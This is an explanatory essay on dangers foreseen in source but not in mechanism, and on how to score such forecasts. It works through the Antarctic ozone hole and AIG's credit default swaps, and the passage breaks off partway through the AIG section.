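# Catastrophes foreseen in general but not in mechanism

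## What it means to foresee a danger but not its mechanism

A forecaster can be right that something is dangerous and still be wrong about how it will cause harm. In the early 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, as a growing source of chlorine in the stratosphere, where chlorine destroys ozone. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences evaluation suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone over a hundred years if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. In 1985 British researchers reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. The loss was in a layer of the atmosphere where no study had predicted that more chlorine would matter, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole* (2014) by Douglass, Newman and Solomon.

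The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller takes a regular fee and pays out if a debt defaults. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 crash, US supervisors had recognised well before the crisis that such contracts could concentrate risk instead of spreading it. A unit of AIG had studied the chance of default, but the damage in 2008 came through a clause that required AIG to hand over collateral when the market value of the debts fell.

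The source of a harm is the substance, activity or agent it comes from, such as CFCs or credit default swaps. The mechanism is the chain of causes from the source to the harm. Partial foresight is a forecast that was right about the source or the kind of harm, but was wrong about the mechanism or didn't include it. The line between source and mechanism is partly a convention, since one could trace AIG's trouble back past the swaps to the mortgages behind them, and from there to house prices. A comparison of the forecast with the event should therefore use the same starting point for both.

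### Taking a forecast apart

A forecast can be split into five components: the source of the danger, the kind of harm, the mechanism, the place or victim, and the size and timing. A forecaster can get any of these right and miss the others.

In a hypothetical furniture factory, an inspector writes that the old wiring in the sanding hall will short-circuit within ten years and set the hall on fire, at a cost of about $200,000. Four years later, an overheated bearing ignites fine wood dust in an extraction duct. The fire travels along the duct and destroys the paint store, and the owner loses $2 million.

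| Component | The inspector's forecast | The event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Old wiring | Wood dust | Wrong |
| Kind of harm | Fire | Fire | Right |
| Mechanism | A short circuit ignites the hall | Dust ignites on a hot bearing and the fire spreads through a duct | Wrong |
| Place or victim | Sanding hall | Paint store | Wrong |
| Size and timing | $200,000, within ten years | $2 million, after four years | Size wrong, timing right |

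The inspector's foresight is partial and slight, because the prediction was right only about the kind of harm and the rough date. Suppose a colleague had instead warned that dust would settle on the heaters and smoulder there. The colleague would also have been wrong about the mechanism but right about the source, and an owner who cleared out the dust on that advice would have prevented the real fire. If the owner had followed the inspector's advice and paid for new wiring, the paint store would still have burned.

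An insurer who wrote only that factories of this type tend to burn made no mistake about the mechanism, because the warning didn't mention one. But the warning also gave the owner nothing to fix. An assessor filling in a table like the one above should therefore be able to enter "blank" as well as "right" or "wrong".

The five components are separate but not independent, because the mechanism often determines where and when the harm occurs and how bad it gets. Douglass and colleagues, for example, describe the ozone loss as unexpected in magnitude, year of onset, region and season. The region and season both follow from the same chemistry, which works only in extreme cold and needs the returning spring sunlight, so counting them as separate failures would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

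### Cases that resemble partial foresight

People sometimes group partly foreseen dangers with events that nobody imagined. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, a summary of a workshop on environmental change, recounts that Senator Bill Bradley once asked a panel of atmospheric scientists what kind of surprises they had in mind. They replied that nobody can know a surprise in advance, then gave sudden shifts in ocean currents, methane from melting permafrost, and super hurricanes as examples. Strictly speaking, none of these could still count as a surprise, so the workshop adopted a broader definition, in which surprise is a condition where "perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectations".

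The same workshop distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and from ignorance, where they do not know that the outcome is possible. Partial foresight can involve more than one of these categories. The factory owner was uncertain about fire and ignorant about bearings and ducts. When nobody has imagined an event, people are ignorant of the harm itself as well as its mechanism.

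An exact warning that somebody ignored is a different case. If a mechanic had written a memo about dust collecting around that particular bearing, and the manager had put it in a drawer, the danger would have been fully foreseen and the failure would have been in the response. Better forecasting would not have helped. This seems to be common. Participants in the Aspen Global Change Institute workshop traced only a few of the environmental surprises they discussed to the phenomenon itself being hard to know, and most to narrow frameworks or to organisations whose goals, structure or deliberate obstruction got in the way. So before concluding that a mechanism was missed, it is worth checking the files to see whether anyone described it.

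Other forecasts were simply wrong. If the inspector had predicted that snow would bring down the roof, the fire would not have confirmed his forecast, because he would have named the wrong source and the wrong kind of harm. He could still have said afterwards that he had always thought the building unsafe. Almost any warning will fit almost any disaster if its author may restate it broadly enough. Comparing forecasts with events therefore requires a separate rule for the level of description, which is how broadly each is described.

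### Why the general claim is more probable

A general claim is always at least as probable as any specific version of it. Every fire that starts in dust is a fire, but some fires start elsewhere. In symbols:

P(fire and dust) ≤ P(fire)

A dust fire can't be more probable than a fire of any kind, and the two are equally probable only if every possible fire would be a dust fire. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the paper that made it famous outside mathematics. The rule holds whether or not the two parts of the claim are related.

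Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a serious fire over ten years at 10% and assigns each possible fire to exactly one cause, with 5% for wiring, 2% for heaters, 1% for dust and 2% for everything else. A fire of any kind is then ten times as probable as a dust fire, so somebody who correctly predicted only a fire deserves less credit than somebody who correctly predicted a dust fire.

The inspector's warning also doesn't depend on the wiring alone. If an electrician shows that the wiring is sound, the 5% risk from wiring is gone, but about 5% remains from other causes. Similarly, a critic who refutes the mechanism in a warning removes only that mechanism's share of the danger. The remaining danger depends on the estimates for other causes, including the 2% for causes that nobody has listed, which is usually the hardest number to defend.

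People often judge a specific description more probable than a general one that includes it. In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, even though it describes only some of the women described by the first. Training helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and who rated each statement on a scale, 36% made the error.

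One objection is that the students took "probable" to mean something like "fitting" or "believable", and other psychologists have argued that much of the error disappears when the question is about frequencies. This is probably partly right. But Tversky and Kahneman also ran a betting game that didn't use the word "probable", with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Players chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up somewhere in twenty rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which could not turn up unless the shorter one did. Of the players betting for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

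The experiments most relevant to forecasting pair an event with a possible cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the next year. The geometric mean of their answers was 2.2%. Other students, asked about a California earthquake that would cause such a flood, gave 3.1%. The more detailed scenario also received the higher estimate among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave 0.14%, while those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break gave 0.47%.

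These are small numbers picked from a coarse scale, so the exact ratio means little, but the direction of the difference is plainly wrong. Ambiguity can't easily explain the error either. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody was comparing an invasion with a break "without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman explain that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely it is that both occur. An invasion would very plausibly lead to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. They add that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. People will therefore tend to overestimate a danger that has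 one plausible scenario and underestimate a danger that has twenty implausible ones. If the second kind of danger does cause harm, it will do so by a route that seemed hardly worth mentioning.

Detail is still useful. A building's owner who knows how a fire might start knows where to put a sprinkler, and working through scenarios can show that an outcome is possible at all. But a forecaster who adds a mechanism to a general warning is claiming more, and should give the more specific forecast a lower probability.

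### Who was surprised

Surprise depends on what people expected, so the claim that "nobody saw it coming" is incomplete without a group and a date. In the case of AIG in July 2007, for example, people in fairly close contact with one another had very different expectations.

AIG's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief risk officer told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they had not known about the collateral terms in the swaps until the demands began to arrive that month. The federal regulator that supervised the whole company had not known either. But Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that sold the swaps, knew about the terms, as did his chief salesman, Alan Frost, and the banks on the other side of the contracts. One AIG trader said that the demand from the investment bank Goldman Sachs had "hit out of the blue", although the contract provided for it. A month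 earlier, policymakers at the Federal Reserve had identified a source of danger but not the mechanism when they remarked that the size and opacity of the credit derivatives market might be a "gathering cloud".

People can know a fact without foreseeing the mechanism it belongs to. Frost said he had believed the terms were standard for the industry, which does not suggest that he expected them to help sink his employer. Goldman may have foreseen more. On the day it made its first formal demand, it also bought protection against a default by AIG itself, though a bank may buy such protection as a routine precaution with any large trading partner. Like Frost, the ozone scientists had a relevant fact available without seeing its significance. Explorers had reported clouds in the polar stratosphere around the beginning of the twentieth century, decades before anyone understood what this essential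 part of the mechanism could do to ozone.

An assessor should therefore separate what a particular person or group had written by a particular date from what someone somewhere could have known by then. The forecaster's record depends on the first. The second is still worth asking about, because it may show that two people each knew half of the answer and never spoke to each other.

### The order of the work

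To judge a case, the assessor first reconstructs the five components of both the forecast and the event, from documents where possible. The assessor then chooses how specific the description should be. Using "a fire" or "a dust fire in an extraction duct" would lead to opposite verdicts on the same inspector, so the assessor has to choose between them before working out a score. Otherwise, the score the assessor wants will influence the choice.

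A forecast may score well by luck, or because the assessor knows what happened and reads it too generously, so the assessor also has to count the forecaster's misses and false alarms. The assessor can then ask how missing the mechanism affected prevention, which is often a separate matter from how well the forecaster did. Clearing away the dust works even if the person who recommended it was thinking of the heaters. The same steps apply to forecasts that are still open, including those about artificial intelligence, except that there is no event to compare them with yet, and the assessor has to decide what to guard against before knowing what will happen.

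## The Antarctic ozone hole of 1985

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages living cells. The forecast that CFCs would thin the ozone layer was based on a cycle of reactions between gases. This cycle does destroy ozone, but it needs free oxygen atoms, and the air where the Antarctic hole opens has almost none in early spring.

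### The chlorine cycle of 1974

CFCs hardly dissolve in water and do not react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so rain does not wash them out and winds spread them around the world. Air rising over the tropics carries some of them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. This process is slow. According to Solomon's 1999 review, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, about a tenth of the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere every five years, which gives CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, a lifetime of about fifty years. Molina and Rowland pointed out that any damage would therefore continue well into the twenty-first century.

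A freed chlorine atom can take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions. In the first, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom and turns back into chlorine. Together, the reactions convert one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine can then start again, so a small amount of it can destroy a great deal of ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone showed that chlorine could work in this way in 1974, the same year that Molina and Rowland published their paper on CFCs.

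The loss of the free oxygen atom matters as much as the loss of the ozone. Sunlight constantly splits ozone into an ordinary oxygen molecule and a free atom, but nearly all of these atoms join another oxygen molecule within seconds and make ozone again, so splitting alone causes almost no net loss of ozone. The chlorine cycle causes a lasting loss because it uses up free atoms that would otherwise have formed ozone again.

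The cycle needs both ClO and free oxygen atoms, and both are scarce in the lower stratosphere. Free oxygen atoms are scarce because the ozone above absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that makes them. ClO is scarce because most of the chlorine is held in two compounds that do not attack ozone, which chemists call reservoirs: hydrogen chloride (HCl), which forms when chlorine reacts with methane, and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which forms when ClO joins nitrogen dioxide. Paul Crutzen calculated in 1974 that both ClO and ozone loss would peak near 40 km. Other researchers measured the ClO peak within a few years.

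Most ozone lies between 10 and 30 km up, so there is little around 40 km. If, say, the layer around 40 km held 5% of the ozone above a town and chlorine destroyed a fifth of that layer's ozone, the town would lose only 1% of its total. Solomon describes the expectation before 1985 as a decline of a few per cent, perhaps observable some time in the twenty-first century.

This chemistry gave no reason to expect Antarctica to differ from other regions. Winds mix CFCs so thoroughly that the air above the South Pole contains nearly as much chlorine as the air above industrial regions. Many of the calculations also could not have shown regional differences. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that recent assessments had relied on models of a single column of air at 30° north, and that people often accepted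 the results by default as estimates for the whole globe.

### The Academy's estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual loss of global ozone before the discovery of the hole.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Estimates of ozone depletion more than doubled and then shrank just before 1985. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the 1979 panel expected half of its predicted 16.5% depletion to occur within thirty years. In a report from about the same time, the British government doubted that such figures meant much, because scientists still understood so little about ozone depletion.

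Different assumptions about future CFC use may explain some of the change, so the four figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the doubt looks justified, because the 1984 range does not overlap with any of the three earlier estimates. This suggests that the ranges were too narrow even for the chemistry the panels knew about. Someone who read only the latest report in early 1985 would have had less reason to worry than a reader in 1979, although CFCs had been building up in the air throughout.

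An appendix to the 1982 National Academies report came closer to identifying the forecast's errors. It said that research had "focused too narrowly" on the total amount of ozone overhead and had paid too little attention to changes by altitude and latitude, two of the things the forecast got wrong. The criticism was about effects on climate, and the appendix did not mention a loss over the poles.

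The forecast also affected what people expected their instruments to find. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on ozone data from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists expected global ozone to fall by about 1% per decade, too little to show up against natural variation for a decade or longer. Contamination dulled the satellite's ultraviolet instruments within a year of its launch in 1978. Although they could still detect a loss of a third, an international panel concluded that they were no longer suitable for detecting changes as small as the models predicted.

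### What the British Antarctic Survey found

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone from its Halley station for decades. Scientists measure the total ozone above a place in Dobson units. A hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and 0 °C. The ozone layer is typically about 300 units, so it would be about three millimetres thick under those conditions.

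Spring ozone over Halley had been falling since the mid-1970s, and in October 1983 it dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. By 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Jonathan Shanklin at first thought the thinning might be peculiar to Antarctica and only of scientific interest. He, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published their results in *Nature* in May 1985.

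| | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5–9% of global ozone (1982 report), then 2–4% (1984 report) | About 30% of October ozone over Halley |
| Date | Over about a century, with little to see before 2000 | Already under way in the mid-1970s |
| Place | The whole globe | Antarctica |
| Season | Blank | Spring, with most of the loss in September |
| Altitude | Greatest near 40 km | About 12 to 25 km |

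The forecast size in the table is an average for the whole globe, while the measured size is for one place in one month, so the measurement does not mean that the world had lost 30% of its ozone. The forecast still underestimated the loss over Antarctica, since it gave no reason to expect more than a few per cent there. The altitude of the loss came from other measurements, because the Halley instrument recorded only total ozone. Balloons sent up by the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi from Syowa station in Antarctica in 1982 gave the first profile of the loss by height.

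Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine from CFCs. They noted that the circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the chlorine and the cold but largely wrong about the mechanism, even though they had the measurements. The mechanism they proposed was a change in the balance between two nitrogen oxides, and it did not involve clouds.

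### Whether satellite software hid the hole

NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but kept them, according to Richard McPeters, who led the team that processed the data. His letter explaining this was printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In a popular version of the story, the software threw the low readings away, and NASA would otherwise have found the hole first. McPeters traced this version to a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview.

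The limit had a technical reason. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software estimated the ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles' totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range. Nobody had reliably measured a total below 180 units before 1983.

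NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so the team did not see the readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. They noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings and checked the satellite against the only ground measurements then available to them, from the American station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units, while the satellite's were below 180. The station's were wrong because its operators had taken them on the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet. The station's measurements for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's, and in December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman's paper came out before the conference took place.

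McPeters and his co-author were defending their own team, and Farman remembered things differently. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman said that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. He thought that NASA had known about the low values by around January 1985. But the conference summary dates from December 1984, and Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular version himself, obtained a copy and published it. The documents favour NASA's account that it noticed the readings before Farman's paper appeared.

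Researchers had already missed other chances to compare their data. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone readings at Halley, and whether a volcanic eruption in Mexico might be responsible. It was the wrong centre, and there is no record that anyone there forwarded the letter to the satellite team. Halley's data did not go to the international archive that NASA consulted. Chubachi reported his low readings at a symposium in Greece in 1984, but according to a timeline by the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, scientists recognised their significance only the next year.

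Schmidt blames the delay mainly on poor communication between groups, which seems fair. The forecast probably contributed too, because to people who expected a change of 1% per decade, a satellite reading far below the ground station's would have looked like a fault in the satellite. But the delay lasted only months, and Schmidt expects that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have found the hole if Farman had not.

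### How chlorine destroyed the Antarctic ozone

The sun sets at the South Pole in late March, and the stratosphere above it cools through the winter. Air farther north is still in sunlight and stays warmer. This temperature difference creates the polar vortex, a ring of westerly winds around the continent that blows at more than 50 metres per second and stops the air inside from mixing with the air outside. According to Douglass and colleagues, older air from higher in the stratosphere sinks inside the vortex during the winter. This air has already passed through the region where sunlight breaks up CFCs, so it is rich in chlorine, but most of the chlorine is still in the two reservoirs.

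At 20 km, the temperature over Antarctica stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October. This is cold enough for thin clouds to form even though the air contains only about five parts per million of water vapour. The particles in these polar stratospheric clouds contain water and nitric acid. On their surfaces, the two reservoirs react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

The reaction is extremely slow between gases but fast on ice. It releases the chlorine from both reservoirs as chlorine gas (Cl₂). It also converts nitrogen to nitric acid (HNO₃), which stays in the cloud particles, and the largest particles fall out of the stratosphere. ClO needs nitrogen dioxide to turn back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine stays active once the nitrogen is gone.

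When the sun returns at the end of winter, visible light is enough to split the chlorine gas into atoms. By summer the air is too warm for the clouds to form, so the ozone loss occurs mostly in spring.

Free chlorine alone would not have produced the hole. In early spring the sun is so low that very little ultraviolet light reaches the lower stratosphere, and without free oxygen atoms the cycle of 1974 stalls after its first step. Most of the destruction comes from a different cycle:

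Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClO₂

ClO₂ + M → Cl + O₂ + M

M stands for any other molecule that takes part in the collision without changing. Two molecules of ClO join into a dimer, or pair, which weak sunlight breaks up, and both chlorine atoms come free again. The cycle turns two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen without the step that required a free oxygen atom.

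The dimer forms only when two ClO molecules meet, so its rate of formation rises with the square of the ClO concentration. With a hundred times as much ClO, dimers form ten thousand times as fast at the same temperature and pressure. A chemist who assumed that most of the chlorine was in the reservoirs would have had little reason to worry about this cycle.

Solomon attributes about 75% of the ozone loss in the hole to the dimer cycle and about 20% to a related cycle that involves bromine, much of it from fire-extinguishing chemicals and the fumigant methyl bromide. In the bromine cycle, one chlorine atom and one bromine atom each take an oxygen atom from ozone, and the resulting ClO and BrO react with each other and free both atoms:

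Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂

BrO + ClO → Br + ClO₂

ClO₂ + M → Cl + O₂ + M

This cycle doesn't need free oxygen atoms either. The stratosphere contains about 200 times less bromine than chlorine, but reservoir compounds release bromine much more readily, so each bromine atom destroys far more ozone.

Together these cycles destroy 1–2% of the ozone per day from late August. By early October almost none remains between about 16 and 20 km. Later in the spring the vortex warms and breaks up, and ozone-rich air flows in. The Arctic has similar amounts of chlorine, but mountains and contrasts between land and sea disturb the northern vortex and keep it warmer, so the clouds are rarer and the losses smaller.

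Researchers put this explanation together in about two years. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) proposed that the reservoirs react on the clouds. It combined this with a cycle of hydrogen compounds, but that cycle turned out to be too slow in early spring to match the observations. Other groups proposed the bromine cycle that year, and Mario and Luisa Molina described the dimer cycle in 1987. Rowland co-authored the 1986 paper on clouds, so he and Mario Molina, who had made the original forecast, both helped find the mechanism it had missed.

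### The rival theories

The New York Times published a satellite map of the hole in November 1985, when at least two explanations that did not involve CFCs were still credible. These explanations and the chlorine theory implied different directions of airflow, amounts of nitrogen oxides and heights of ozone loss, so measurements could distinguish between them.

According to the dynamical theory, the returning sun warmed the cold polar air and made it rise, which drew up ozone-poor air from the lower atmosphere without destroying any ozone. Satellite maps made this plausible. Bowman (1986) found that the date the vortex broke up varied greatly from year to year and could strongly affect the monthly averages, and he suggested that changes in circulation had contributed to the long-term decline.

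Researchers tested the theory with tracers, substances that travel with the air and hardly react. Nitrous oxide enters the atmosphere near the ground and becomes scarcer with height in the stratosphere, so air rising into the hole should have brought plenty of it. Measurements of nitrous oxide, other long-lived gases and fine particles showed that the air over Antarctica was sinking in spring. Temperature records also showed little or no cooling in the winters before the ozone fell. The later changes in spring temperature resulted mainly from the ozone loss, since ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight.

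The solar theory was that nitrogen oxides had destroyed the ozone. High solar activity produces these gases high in the atmosphere, and the sun had been very active around 1980. If the gases sank into the polar stratosphere, they could destroy ozone in a chemical cycle much like that of chlorine. Solar storms had already caused brief ozone losses in this way, so the mechanism was known to work.

But the solar theory required unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides over Antarctica, while the chlorine theory required unusually small amounts, because nitrogen dioxide reacts with ClO and stops it from destroying ozone. Two sets of measurements published before the discovery, in 1978 and 1984, had shown little nitrogen dioxide there, and new measurements from the ground and from aircraft confirmed this. The solar theory also implied greater ozone losses at higher altitudes, but the loss occurred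 only between about 12 and 25 km.

These results counted against the rival theories, but the chlorine theory still needed evidence of its own. Instruments at McMurdo Station in Antarctica found about one part per billion of ClO near 20 km in September, roughly a hundred times what reactions among gases alone could explain. In 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew south from Chile into the vortex and recorded a steep increase in ClO to about the same level. At the measured concentrations, the chlorine and bromine cycles would remove nearly all of the ozone near 20 km in 40 to 60 days, which roughly matches the observed loss. Chemists confirmed in the laboratory that HCl and chlorine nitrate react readily on ice.

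Solomon attributes about 85% of the chlorine in the stratosphere in 1992 to human activity. Rain removes nearly all the chlorine from sea salt and volcanoes before it can reach the stratosphere. Air entering the stratosphere in the tropics that year contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine from CFCs, 0.5–0.6 from methyl chloride (the one important natural source), and 0.1–0.2 from hydrogen chloride. The forecasters had therefore been right about the source, though scientists were still debating the cause of the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in 1987.

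### Clues available before 1985

Several parts of the mechanism were on record before anyone reported the hole. Robert Falcon Scott's diary for 1 August 1911 describes a brilliant iridescent cloud over Antarctica. In 1982 a group led by Patrick McCormick published satellite observations of such clouds and named them "polar stratospheric clouds". The clouds appeared over Antarctica from June to late September, at temperatures below about −73 °C and heights of about 12 to 25 km, almost exactly the height range of the ozone loss. They were more common over Antarctica than over the Arctic.

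The other important clue came in the late 1970s, when the atmospheric scientist John Noxon found that the amount of nitrogen dioxide fell abruptly towards the poles. An international assessment listed this "Noxon cliff" as an open problem in stratospheric chemistry. Other researchers had measured unusually large amounts of nitric acid in the polar stratosphere. Reactions on cloud particles that turn nitrogen oxides into nitric acid would explain both observations. ClO cannot easily return to its reservoir when nitrogen dioxide is scarce, so the cliff was a sign that chlorine might behave differently near the poles.

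Solomon wrote that "arguably, the ozone hole might have been predicted" if scientists had understood the cliff better in the early 1980s. Her opinion carries weight because she helped solve the problem, but she was writing with hindsight. The cliff appeared in both hemispheres and did not by itself point to Antarctica. A chemist would have had to connect it with the clouds and then guess that HCl and chlorine nitrate react on ice, which no laboratory had yet shown. Even then, the chemist could not have calculated the size of the loss, because the dimer cycle was still unknown. When Solomon and her colleagues made the connection with the clouds in 1986, they already knew how much ozone had disappeared, and they still chose a cycle that was too slow.

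By about 1982, it seems, scientists could have warned that chlorine might be unusually active in the cold polar air, though they probably could not have forecast a 30% loss of ozone. That warning would still have been useful, because it would have given somebody a reason to look at the October readings from Halley, Syowa and the satellite together.

Farman thought the problem was partly how scientists divided the work. In the interview quoted under Schmidt's article, he described a gulf between the people who wrote papers and those who made observations, and said that theoretical chemists had no idea what the Antarctic atmosphere was like. In hindsight, he thought Antarctica was obviously the place to look, and he included himself among those who had missed this.

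### The loss that the forecasters did describe

The predicted ozone loss near 40 km also occurred. By the 1990s, satellite and ground measurements showed a decline of about 10% there, greatest at roughly the height Crutzen had calculated in 1974. Chemists had also predicted less ClO and a smaller ozone loss in the tropics than nearer the poles, because rising tropical air carries methane into the upper stratosphere, where it turns chlorine into HCl. Satellite measurements later confirmed both predictions.

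The 1974 mechanism was therefore operating where the forecasters had expected. It did much less damage than the one they had missed, because a 10% loss of the thin ozone at 40 km is a small part of the total, while the Antarctic loses about half of all the ozone overhead each September. Some of the missed surface reactions also occur outside the vortex, on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes. Volcanic eruptions add to these droplets, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, ozone losses there reached a record.

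## AIG and its credit default swaps in 2008

In September 2008 AIG, which had about $1 trillion in assets, came within days of bankruptcy, partly because it owed cash on its swaps before any loss of principal had been recorded on the debt it had insured. The clauses that did much of the damage were in contracts AIG had signed, so its managers could have read them, whereas no chemist in 1974 knew the reactions that would later open the ozone hole.

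### Credit default swaps and super-senior tranches

The buyer of a credit default swap pays the seller a regular fee. If the borrower misses a promised payment on the insured debt, the seller must pay the buyer the difference between the debt's face value and what it is then worth. A bank that holds a risky bond can buy a swap to protect itself, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance.

For the seller, a swap is also a hidden form of borrowing. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, give the example of a firm that borrows $50 at 5% and buys one-year bonds that pay 15%. If the bonds pay in full, the firm collects $57.50, owes $52.50 and earns $5. If the bonds lose $20, the firm has $30 left and loses $22.50. A firm that sells a swap on the same bonds for a $5 fee faces the same gain or loss, but no loan appears on its balance sheet. At the end of 2007, AIG's assets were 11 times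 its equity (assets minus debts). Counting its swaps as borrowing raises the ratio to 16.

The swaps that hurt AIG most covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank gathers a pool of debts, such as mortgage bonds, and divides the income from the pool into slices called tranches. The tranches have a strict order. Losses fall on the lowest one until it is worth nothing, then on the next, and so on. The super-senior tranche is at the top, above even tranches with the best possible credit rating, AAA. If L is the pool's total loss and A is the combined size of the lower tranches, then

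Loss to the super-senior tranche = max(0, L − A)

In a $125 million pool with lower tranches totaling $25 million, a $20 million loss does not reach the super-senior tranche, but a $31 million loss costs it $6 million. Its losses begin at $25 million, which is called its attachment point.

### How a seller can run out of cash without a default

Suppose a bank owns the $100 million super-senior tranche of that pool and pays an insurer 0.1% a year, or $100,000, to protect it. The contract also lets the bank demand collateral, a deposit it holds in case the insurer cannot pay later. Such a demand is called a collateral call.

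In this contract, the insurer must deposit any fall in the tranche's market value beyond a threshold of $4 million. The threshold disappears if the credit rating agencies downgrade the insurer. With P for the market value and T for the threshold, both in millions of dollars,

Collateral = max(0, 100 − P − T)

| Step | Market value | Threshold | Total collateral | Change in collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
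| The contract begins | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The price falls | 90 | 4 | 6 | +6 |
| The price falls again | 85 | 4 | 11 | +5 |
| The agencies downgrade the insurer | 85 | 0 | 15 | +4 |
| The borrowers repay in full | 100 | 0 | 0 | −15 |

Nobody in the pool has defaulted at any step. The price can fall because investors expect more defaults, or because many holders need to sell at once. By the third row, the insurer has deposited as much as it would earn in fees over 110 years. If it had started with $12 million in cash, it would have survived both price falls but failed on the day of the downgrade, when the price did not move. If it could have raised the last $4 million, it would eventually have got all its deposits back.

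When the tranche's price falls, new protection on it costs more than the insurer charges, so accounting rules also require the insurer to report a loss on the contract, known as a mark-to-market loss or write-down. Large reported losses may lead the rating agencies to downgrade the insurer, which brings further collateral calls.

### What AIG had sold

A subsidiary called AIG Financial Products sold the swaps. By the end of 2007 they covered $527 billion of debt, including $230 billion of corporate loans, $149 billion of prime residential mortgages and $70 billion of other corporate debt. The remaining $78 billion was super-senior tranches of "multisector" CDOs, which were backed by several types of debt, but mostly by American mortgages. Many of these mortgages were subprime, meaning they went to borrowers with weak credit.

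The total size of AIG's swap portfolio is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The multisector swaps made up 15% of the portfolio but caused 98% of its losses in 2007. European banks had bought most of the swaps on loans and prime mortgages to reduce the capital regulators required them to hold, and AIG's reported loss on these in 2008 was only 0.1% of the amount insured.

AIG made almost no attempt to offset these positions with others that would gain if house prices fell. The collateral terms varied widely. Goldman Sachs, with $17.1 billion of swaps, could demand collateral once the insured tranches had fallen 4% in value, as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA range. For the French bank Société Générale, with $18.6 billion, the usual threshold was 8%. Royal Bank of Scotland could demand collateral after any fall, and some contracts did not require collateral. AIG sold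 more than half of its swaps after losing its AAA rating in 2005, so it had recent evidence that its rating could fall.

According to Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, employees at AIG Financial Products and risk managers at the parent company grew worried about the mortgage market at about the same time in late 2005. An internal email from February 2006 recorded the decision to stop insuring CDOs of subprime debt because of falling lending standards and trends in the housing market. But AIG Financial Products completed deals already under way and kept the old ones. When borrowers repaid their mortgages, the managers of some CDOs could also replace those loans with new ones from 2006 and 2007, which turned out to be especially likely to default.

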